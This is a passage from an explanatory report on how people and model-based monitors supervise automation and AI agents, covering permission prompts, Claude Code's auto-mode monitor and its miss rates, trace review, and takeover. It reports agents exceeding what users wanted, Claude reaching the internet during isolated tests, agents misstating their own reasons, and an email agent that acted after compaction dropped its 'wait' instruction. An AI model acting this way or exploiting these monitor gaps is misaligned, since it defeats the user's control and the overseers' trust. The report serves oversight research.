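Later work supports the main finding. In another 1993 experiment, May and colleagues varied the routine's reliability and found that people caught more of its failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they checked by hand. Nasrin Bagheri and Greg Jamieson found in 2004 that the problem was more likely when nobody explained the automation's behaviour. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that it affects experts as well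 as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

People show automation bias when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automatic aid.

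In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticized the word "complacency". They argued that missing a failure does not prove a person complacent, because even someone who looks as often as they should will miss some. One also has to show that the person looked less often than the best strategy requires. Under the looking rule, if a routine catches 90% of malfunctions, those left for the person are ten times rarer, and the best interval between looks is about three times longer. A subject who turns to the steering may therefore be using their attention sensibly.

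This criticism is fair to the subjects, but it doesn't explain why people stayed alert when the routine's reliability switched. A routine that alternates between high and low reliability fails less often than one that is always unreliable, so people have less reason to check it. A plausible explanation is that people notice change, and each drop in reliability reminded them that the routine could fail. The experiment also had to include enough failures to measure within a few hours. Real automation can go months without one, which probably makes the problem worse.

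### Awareness without control

An operator who no longer carries out a task may lose track of its state even while watching it. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and made them perform worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

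Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the effect among expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested it. In answer to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning said that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and doubted that anyone could predict performance in complex systems from experiments on simple ones.

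The evidence is no clearer for drivers who supervise a partly automated car. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but other studies did not.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating automation as a single quantity. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that automated different parts of a task. When the machine carried out the actions, people performed best in normal conditions but recovered worse after a failure. When the machine chose among the options, people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation. Automating a decision may leave people more attention for understanding the process, but they lose one way of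 learning what the process is doing when the actions are automated.

### What helps, and what it costs

Alarms are the most obvious remedy because they check the process continuously and leave the supervisor free between faults, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off in only 1% of checks on a healthy process. If one check in a thousand falls on a real fault, about ten alarms in eleven will be false. Network security analysts work in roughly these conditions, sifting long lists of mostly false alerts. A 2004 thesis, *Type of automation failure*, found that false alarms lowered trust significantly more than missed faults did. Designers can make an alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss more faults. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that somebody also has to notice when the alarm itself has stopped working, and after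 months of good service nobody is likely to be checking.

Better displays make each look more likely to succeed. People detect signals more easily when they are stronger, when they last longer (up to about four seconds), and when they come as both a sound and a light. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also recommends showing the normal value beside the current one, because remembering it takes effort. On the tank's panel, a shaded band marking the heater's usual power would reveal the leak even to an operator who had never learned the figure. Chen and colleagues describe displays for uncrewed vehicles that show what the automation intends to do next, and event lists that help an operator catch up after an interruption.

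Designers of a summary display have to know in advance which comparisons will matter, and a summary built around expected faults can hide an unexpected one. Sheridan and Hennessy suggest offering alternative displays, some condensed and some giving direct access to the details, but the operator then has to decide when to switch.

Active tasks are meant to keep the operator's mind on the process. The classic example is keeping a written log, but Bainbridge points out that people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Leaving the operator some of the real work is a stronger measure, but it gives up part of the benefit of automation. The work also has to concern the process at risk. Parasuraman's subjects were active throughout, but their steering probably drew their attention away from the malfunctions. Sharing a job can also hurt performance. In the experiment that automated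 different parts of a task, people and machine generating options together did worse than either alone.

Adaptive automation can help keep a supervisor alert without making the machine unreliable. It returns a task to the person for a time and then takes it back, an approach Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported in 1996 that a short spell of manual control improved monitoring afterwards. The drawbacks are a heavier workload during that spell and a risk of confusion over who is in control.

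Airports use another method, adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often and can get immediate feedback. In the earlier example, where one look in a hundred finds a fault, adding nine fake faults for every real one would raise that to about one in ten if the number of looks stayed the same. But fake faults take time to deal with, and a supervisor who has seen many of them may assume a real fault is fake. They are also harder to add to a running plant than to a picture, since a false reading could provoke a harmful response.

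How the work is arranged also matters. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on results could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to try harder did nothing. Noyes reports that shorter working periods also helped, as did amphetamines for a limited time. Breaks need relief staff and a handover, and they may not suit every job. In the breast screening study, experts called back more women after a break, so compulsory breaks could lead to more healthy women being sent for tests.

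A second watcher helps less reliably than theory predicts. If two people each miss half the faults and their misses are independent, together they should miss only a quarter. In experiments, some teams did better than a lone watcher, others did no better, and one did worse. One study found that a companion improved the watcher's performance only if the companion could see how well the watcher was doing.

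Training works best when the signal is always the same. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider eliminated the decline in vigilance by giving people several hundred practice trials, until they responded to the signal automatically. A supervisor can't practise this way for a fault that has never occurred. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

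## Monitoring AI agents and reviewing their work

The operator of the hot-water tank knows what temperature the water should be and can read its actual temperature on a gauge. Someone supervising an AI agent often has neither an exact target nor a gauge. If the shop owner asks for a friendly refund notice, thousands of different notices would do, and no instrument can measure how far a particular one falls short, so the owner has to read it and judge what it means.

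*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as observing a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks, such as performance thresholds, legal standards or professional norms. For much of an agent's work, the only benchmark is what the supervisor wanted, and that can change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using Magentic-UI, a program whose agent operates a web browser, often revised their idea of a correct result as the agent worked. One user noticed an error and decided it was acceptable.

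### What there is to look at

| What the supervisor looks at | What it shows | What the supervisor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | the order of steps, the commands, the pages and files the agent opened | the one step that mattered, among hundreds of routine ones |
| File changes | every line the agent added or removed | anything outside the files, such as a sent email |
| Finished product | whether it works in the cases the supervisor tries | the cases nobody tries, and how the agent got there |
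| Agent's summary | the main result, in a paragraph | steps that the summary omits or misdescribes |

The shop owner can check the postcode repair in a minute by looking at the file changes, since only one line is different. File changes would be nearly useless for checking a job that also issued refunds. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a short summary can hide the point at which the agent took the decisive action.

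A supervisor who relies on an agent's displayed reasoning to learn why it did something still has to compare that reasoning with the agent's commands, because the reasoning can be wrong. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and equally confident when it was wrong.

### During the run and after it

A supervisor monitors an agent during a run, while there is still time to change its course, and reviews the work once the run is over. Of the two, only monitoring can prevent an irreversible action, such as sending an email to four thousand customers. It also saves time when an agent misunderstands the job in the first minute and would otherwise spend an hour working on the wrong page.

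Review can catch faults that are visible only in the work as a whole, such as two parts of a program that handle dates differently, or an item missing from a list. A person monitoring the run can't know that an item is missing until the agent has finished the list. Reviewers can also work at their own pace and return to a doubtful passage, as the experts reading breast X-rays could, while a person monitoring has to keep up with the agent. A reviewer can find in the trace that the agent used a forbidden tool, but only after it has happened.

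How much this delay matters depends on how many actions are irreversible. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses how customers use Anthropic's Claude models. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to be irreversible. That is a low risk for a single call, but a job with 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible ones on average if they were spread evenly. They are probably concentrated in some jobs, while many others contain none. The 0.8% figure may also be inaccurate, because Claude itself classified the calls and judged each one without seeing the rest of the job.

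Many runs are too short to monitor. In Claude Code, half of all turns (the stretches of work before the agent stops) last less than about 45 seconds, so the supervisor can wait and review the result. Waiting is less suitable for the longest turns, which have grown longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study seldom monitored closely, even when they could have. They glanced at the log or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Like the heater's power on the tank's panel, such a sign shows that something may be wrong but not what. An agent that does the wrong thing quickly and smoothly gives no such sign.

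Reviewing also takes time, because people read code they didn't write, including an agent's, more slowly than their own. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Some of the developers responded by reading every line of code that would join a larger system but letting the agent run freely on demonstrations they would throw away.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt lets a supervisor judge an action before it has any effect, without following the whole run. If the owner asked the agent to tidy the test orders and the prompt shows a command that deletes all orders, the owner can reject it with one click and prevent the loss.

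Asking for approval works only if the supervisor reads the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a person who studied every command would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. The August article also describes an experiment that provides better evidence.

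A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, an approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

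Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live shop. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because people normally approve prompts from the start. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

The false-alarm calculation in the previous section explains why. If an agent asks for approval before every command and one command in a thousand is dangerous, 999 of every thousand prompts are false alarms. Reading a hundred prompts carefully, at 20 seconds each, also takes 33 minutes, almost all of it spent on harmless commands such as listing the files in a folder.

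Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

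Experience has a similar effect. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary.

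That interpretation is plausible, but the figures are only weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate would rise with automatic approval even if nobody watched more closely. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake, either. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more attentive, from the start.

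Shi and DiFranzo argue that checkpoints should be better placed, because constant approval produces habit and superficial consent. They would ask for a person's attention before changes that are serious or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when the action affects someone other than the user. Developers rarely explain how they make this choice. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described how the system records its actions, but only six clearly described where its checkpoints are. Companies may have checkpoints that they don't describe publicly.

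People seem to check more carefully when questions are rarer and more meaningful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of its permission prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, and a user who rejects one loses only a little time. Still, the shop owner can judge whether "replace the address table" is a good idea more easily than whether a line of shell commands is safe.

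### How well people find the errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people judge an agent's finished code. Their 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, which produced correct code in some tasks and faulty code in others. Some of the faulty code failed the automatic checks, and the rest had silent faults, so it passed the checks and looked plausible. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their pulse changed, and asked how confident they were.

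Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent faults, and were often highly confident when they did. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and some produced it but misread it. For example, if the repaired postcode check rejects postcodes typed in small letters, an owner who tests it by loading the page and entering one postcode in capitals will miss the fault.

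Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Developers with this habit could miss the silent faults in the experiment, which were the ones the tests did not cover. Tests are still useful because they make some silent faults visible, and people catch visible faults easily.

Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described much the same pattern. One didn't look at the agent's work much unless something was broken. Another became careful again after discovering that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake, but one admitted that when busy they might not notice they were doing it. A long exchange doesn't show that someone is being careful either, since a person can spend an hour typing "yes" and "this did not work, fix this" without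 considering the substance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how the presentation of the trace affects people's ability to find errors. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and read the whole trace. Excluding runs that hit the time limit or a technical problem, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna starters, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

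The one failed pizza order shows how a trace can mislead. The trace listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. The participant could have checked the browser window, which was on the same screen. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and one found it hard to follow again after looking away.

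The second study compared three kinds of summary. Another 12 people saw finished tasks and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification, fewer with one built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. They also liked the specification summary best and the flowchart least.

For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old display, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could miss a moderate gain in accuracy. But a display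 that makes people faster and more confident without making them more accurate could do harm, because confident supervisors may stop checking.

People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. An outline of the process encourages this, because the outline can be sensible even when one step went wrong. For example, the aquarium calculation could follow all the right steps and still use the wrong ticket price for a two-year-old. A list of every step would include the wrong price, but a reader could easily miss it among the other details. Yet participants felt lost when the display left out the process. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they suggest organising the display around the outcome and letting users open the trace from there.

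A supervisor who knows the subject may catch faults that don't appear in the trace. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several other agents. The person caught 12% of the other agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third, not counting errors that nobody noticed. In one case, the person saw that the measurements had shifted from a material's layered structure toward its hexagonal one, which led the agents to find and correct a bias in their data collection. The agents were better at tracing problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

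### Models that check agents

Because people read so little of what agents do, developers increasingly use another language model to monitor them. The monitor can read the agent's actions, its displayed reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). It can block an action before it takes effect or review the work afterwards.

Claude Code's "auto mode", which became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026, is a monitor of the first kind. Routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. A model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on all other actions, erring towards blocking, and anything it flags gets a second, slower assessment. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

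In the experiment with the paid testers, this system blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Its error rates on real work, from Anthropic's earlier tests, are more informative. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of employees' work, and let through 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the monitor would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be false alarms. That ratio would be unworkable for a human supervisor, but here a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again, and the person never sees it.

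In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified an action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Deciding what a user has agreed to requires judging what they meant, which is also the hard part for a human supervisor.

Models can also review far more than people can. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests that were meant to be isolated from it, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the four again shows that Claude could recognise incidents of that type. The review is weaker evidence about harmful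 behaviour that the scan did not target or that Claude would not have seen as harmful.

The main objection to this arrangement is that a reviewing model may share the agent's errors. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may do the work and produce the explanation, tests and statement of confidence that justify it. They found clear evidence of an independent validator in only four of their 63 documents.

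A reviewer misses more failures when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 runs and a reviewer catches 80% of the failures, missing four. Now suppose half of the failures come from a vague instruction that the agent and reviewer misread in the same way. The reviewer misses all ten of those and two of the rest, for a total of twelve. A stronger reviewer that misread the instruction in the same way would help little, because it would still miss those ten.

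A second look can still be useful, even by the same model. In the X-ray experiments, the lead agent made the largest share of the errors but caught many of its own, and these self-corrections made up 16% to 29% of all corrections. Models catch slips this way because a slip usually conflicts with something else on the page. But a model may not notice that it has misread the goal if nothing it can see conflicts with that misreading.

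Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee an independent check either. The monitor in the tester experiment let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them (about 5%), when at their usual rate they would have refused about 16. The commands the monitor missed therefore seem to have been harder than average for people to catch too, though six refusals are too few to be sure.

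Giving the reviewer different information is one way to make it more independent. Anthropic's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's explanations, so that it judges the action and not the argument for it. When the developers added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the monitor did worse on their tests. The participants who trusted a reasonable process showed that people have a similar weakness. Before reading the agent's account of the repair, the shop owner can similarly write down a few postcodes that must work.

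Monitoring by models also depends on how much an agent's behaviour and reasoning reveal. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, calls this "monitorability", the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is working as intended. Taylor and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tracking what agents do is all the more important because developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended.

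Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiments suggest checking a few places, knowing what would count as an error, because people who give a plausible result only a general look tend to find it fine.

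## Intervening: when to step in and how to take over

Noticing a fault does little good unless the supervisor then interrupts the process. Suppose the shop owner's agent is rewriting 200 product descriptions and starts turning them into French. The owner can stop the agent and leave the work as it stands, redirect it with a new instruction such as "keep them in English", or take over and write the rest by hand. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the US Army, gives Sheridan's later definition of intervening, which covers two of these options: updating the machine's instructions and taking direct control.

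A supervisor also intervenes when a task is finished, because the machine may not detect that it is. An agent asked to improve the descriptions, for example, can keep improving them until the owner decides they are good enough, ends the run and gives it the next job.

To stop a machine, the supervisor only has to suspect that something is wrong. To redirect it, the supervisor must also know what is wrong. Taking over also requires knowing how much of the work is done and how to do the rest.

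### Diagnosis

Diagnosis means working out what has gone wrong and why. Some of Sheridan's lists make it a separate function, perhaps because noticing a problem doesn't tell the operator how to respond. When the hot-water tank's heater uses more power than usual, the cause could be a leak, torn insulation or a cold day, and the operator can tell which by checking the water level and the room temperature. A leak requires closing a valve at once, torn insulation can be repaired later, and a cold day requires no action.

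Bainbridge treats diagnosis as a separate skill from manual control. An operator uses manual control to steady a faulty process, but must reason to find the fault in order to shut the process down or recover it. An operator may be good at one skill and poor at the other.

Diagnosis is much easier when the operator has met the fault before. Hawley and colleagues describe a scheme by Jens Rasmussen that sorts an operator's work into three kinds. Skilled actions, such as typing a command, need no conscious control. For familiar problems, the operator applies a stored rule, such as "if the level is falling, close the valve". When no rule fits, the operator has to reason from an understanding of how the process works. Bainbridge notes that pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, if the fault shows in steady readings. Faults that show as a change over time need a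 simulator that shows the readings changing. Neither kind of training prepares people for an unknown fault, so she recommends practising general problem-solving strategies.

There is also a case for not listing diagnosis as a separate function. Operators diagnose partly by looking, which is monitoring, and partly by trying things, which is intervening. Diagnosis doesn't have to come before intervention either, since a supervisor who can stop a machine with little disruption should often do so first and find the cause afterwards.

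### Deciding whether to step in

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight of AI as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and intervene. The intervention changes the system, so the overseers monitor the result and the loop begins again. Deciding is a separate step because an overseer may reasonably decide to do nothing.

The loop has no diagnosis step. To assess risk, a person judges how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, which is sometimes possible without knowing the cause. In one of their examples, a radiologist sees that an AI tool has misread a brain scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, and changes the tool's report without needing to know why the tool failed. Diagnosis is left to people with more time and data, such as a safety officer who can look for a pattern across many such errors. The hospital can then restrict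 the tool or report the problem to its maker.

Gaube and colleagues also count flagging a case and retraining a model as interventions. This report uses a narrower definition that excludes retraining, because retraining changes future runs without interrupting a current one. Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a research seminar, and they have tried using it to document who does what in four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. They have not tested whether overseers who follow it catch more errors.

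The deciding step can be put as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that something is wrong, *H* the harm that stopping now would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the shop owner sees the agent open the pricing code. Stopping the agent to check takes two minutes, and a wrong change would take an hour to repair. The owner should stop the agent if the chance of a wrong change is above 2/60, or one in thirty, even though most such stops will turn out to have been unnecessary.

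Waiting for more evidence makes the supervisor more certain but leaves less harm to prevent. If half the damage has already happened, *H* is 30 minutes and the threshold doubles to one in fifteen. If the action is irreversible, *H* is zero once the action is complete. The rule also explains why chemical plant operators hesitate where the shop owner needn't, since an unnecessary shutdown may lose them a day's production.

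### Taking over a robot arm

SUPERMAN's operator could interrupt a running program in three ways.

| Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull the manual control | The operator takes control of the moving arm at once |
| Press STOP | The arm halts, and the operator can continue the program, jump to another step or go back to manual control |
| Hit the red panic button | The arm and its electronics lose power |

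When the arm hit something and stopped itself, the computer beeped rapidly, backed the arm away to relieve the pressure, and waited for the operator to choose whether to continue or stop.

Pulling the control to take over creates a problem that pilots don't have. A pilot's stick sets how fast the aircraft turns, so when the autopilot disengages, the aircraft starts turning at the rate the pilot asks for. SUPERMAN's replica arm instead sets the robot arm's position. The replica stays still while a program moves the robot arm, so the two are usually in different places at takeover. If the operator's hand were at 10 cm and the robot's at 22 cm, connecting them directly would make the robot jump 12 cm.

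Brooks and Sheridan considered making the replica follow the robot throughout, but some of the robot's movements were too complicated for a person's hand to follow. Instead, the computer adds the 12 cm difference to the operator's position, so that the robot stays where it is, and then gradually reduces the difference to zero. If it removes 4 cm a second, the two arms match after three seconds. During that time, if the operator moves forward at 5 cm a second, the robot advances at only 1 cm a second.

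Removing the difference faster can be worse, because at 12 cm a second the robot would move 7 cm backwards in the first second while the operator pushed forwards. Removing it slowly is also bad, because the joints of the two arms stay at different angles for longer, and a push in one direction can move the robot's hand in another. Brooks and Sheridan cite a finding by Vertut that operators could compensate when the control was rotated 30 degrees from the robot, but did badly beyond 45. Brooks and Sheridan chose the rate by asking two people what felt right, and let the operator increase it by holding down STOP.

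They also tested takeovers with two people, who each practised each way of controlling the arm for 15 minutes. The robot drew a random path on paper. If it entered a marked circle, the subject had to take over and steer it round an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as possible. Subjects did this three times with a joystick that set the arm's speed and three times with the replica arm. With the joystick they took two seconds longer on average and generally finished less accurately. Subjects strayed furthest from the best path after abrupt changes of direction, and one subject using the joystick was 7.2 inches off at one such point. Two subjects are too few to settle which control is better, but the large errors just after takeover fit the results of later experiments with drivers.

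When a program finished normally, the robot arm returned to where the operator had left it and then the operator regained control, so the two arms already matched.

### Taking over half-finished code

A programmer who takes over from an AI agent faces a similar mismatch between what they believe about the code and what is in it. Suppose the agent is renaming a function that appears in twelve files and the programmer stops it after seven. If the programmer thinks the agent has not started, they will write new code with the old name, and the program will fail in places that seem unrelated to the edit.

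The programmer has to remove the mismatch themselves, without a computer reducing it a little each second. They can list the changed files, read the changes, and run the tests before deciding whether to finish the renaming or undo it. Unlike the undersea arm, the code usually doesn't change in the meantime, so they can take their time unless another agent is still working on it.

Restoring the version saved before the run removes the mismatch completely, much as SUPERMAN's arm did by returning to its starting place. The programmer then knows exactly what the code contains, but loses any good work the agent did. Restoring also doesn't undo anything outside the saved files, such as a message the agent has already sent.

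### Bainbridge's argument

The operator who takes over has to do the work, and Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes people worse at the very work it leaves them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest includes taking over when something is wrong, which needs unusual actions and more than average skill.
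3. Skill and knowledge of the process depend on regular use, and the operator used to get that by running the process.
4. Good decisions also depend on knowing the current state of the process, which takes time to build up.
5. Automation therefore leaves the operator with the hardest cases and takes away the practice and awareness needed to handle them.

On the third premise, Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. An operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. After taking over, they also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy control. On the fourth, Bainbridge mentions that manual operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift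 to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within a minute has had no such preparation.

The first two premises are weaker where the right response to trouble is simple. If shutting down is cheap and safe, a machine can do it, and the operator never faces the hard case. The third is weaker if operators practise elsewhere, such as in a simulator. Bainbridge accepts both points, but replies that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She also observes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, so those who run the most successful automation may need the most training.

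The argument also doesn't show that automation makes things worse overall. Suppose a person working by hand makes a serious mistake once in 200 hours. An automatic system fails once in 1,000 hours, and the operator, out of practice, mishandles half of those failures. Serious mistakes now happen once in 2,000 hours, a tenth as often, even though the operator has become much worse at the job. Bainbridge's point still matters because better preparation could prevent many of the remaining mistakes.

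*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later study of published or reported cases, concludes that the ironies persist even though technology has become faster and more reliable. Such cases cannot show how common the ironies are.

### What happens when automation fails

Experiments support part of Bainbridge's argument. In a simulated military targeting task, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave people an automatic aid that was right in 60% or 80% of cases. Hawley and colleagues report that the more reliable aid did more harm when it failed, which fits the lumberjack effect.

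The clearest measurements come from driving, because researchers can time when the car hands over control and when the driver acts. In 1997 Neville Stanton and colleagues had people drive in a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When the system malfunctioned, a third of the drivers failed to regain control before a collision.

Warning drivers helps, but the timing matters. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but drove worse than those with seven. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 67 metres in the extra two seconds.

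In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 miles an hour when nothing was wrong. Drivers typically took about four and a half seconds, or about six if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels half a mile in 26 seconds. Regaining steady control takes longer than taking the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

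Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that people took over sooner in more urgent situations, so drivers may be slow in calm conditions partly by choice. But drivers also took over sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. People in experiments tend to expect something to happen, so a driver whose car has behaved perfectly for six months may be slower than any of the averages.

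Even attentive drivers may need the warning. Trent Victor and colleagues tested drivers on a track in 2018 in a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 still crashed into an obstacle while looking at it. Unlike Parasuraman's subjects, who missed malfunctions, these drivers saw the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

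### Patriot missile crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defense missile batteries fired on eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three crew members died. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

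In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. After the first incident, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher that was ready could fire, and one did. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

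A board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, because the available evidence would have justified aborting the missile after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist, thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He said the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Army had asked Hawley's group in 2004 to find out how the incidents happened. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training and procedures never took this into account. Crews practised drills until they were good at them, and the Army evaluated them on those drills. Hawley and colleagues add that trainees learned facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but got little practice at deciding what to do in a given situation. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts. The culture in Patriot units encouraged quick reactions and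 unquestioning trust in the system.

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode, so he had some interest in seeing his warning confirmed. But the board of inquiry also criticised the rote training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separately recommended more human control and practice with confusing situations that crews were not told about in advance.

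In the earlier work he recommended more expert crews and a bigger role for them, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training would mean and doubted that anyone could reliably supervise such a system. The automatic mode gave crews few points at which they could influence an engagement, however skilled they were.

### An agent that did not stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of an AI agent connected to her email, in an account reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2026). The agent ran on the open-source program OpenClaw. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of a long task to make room in the model's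 input. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

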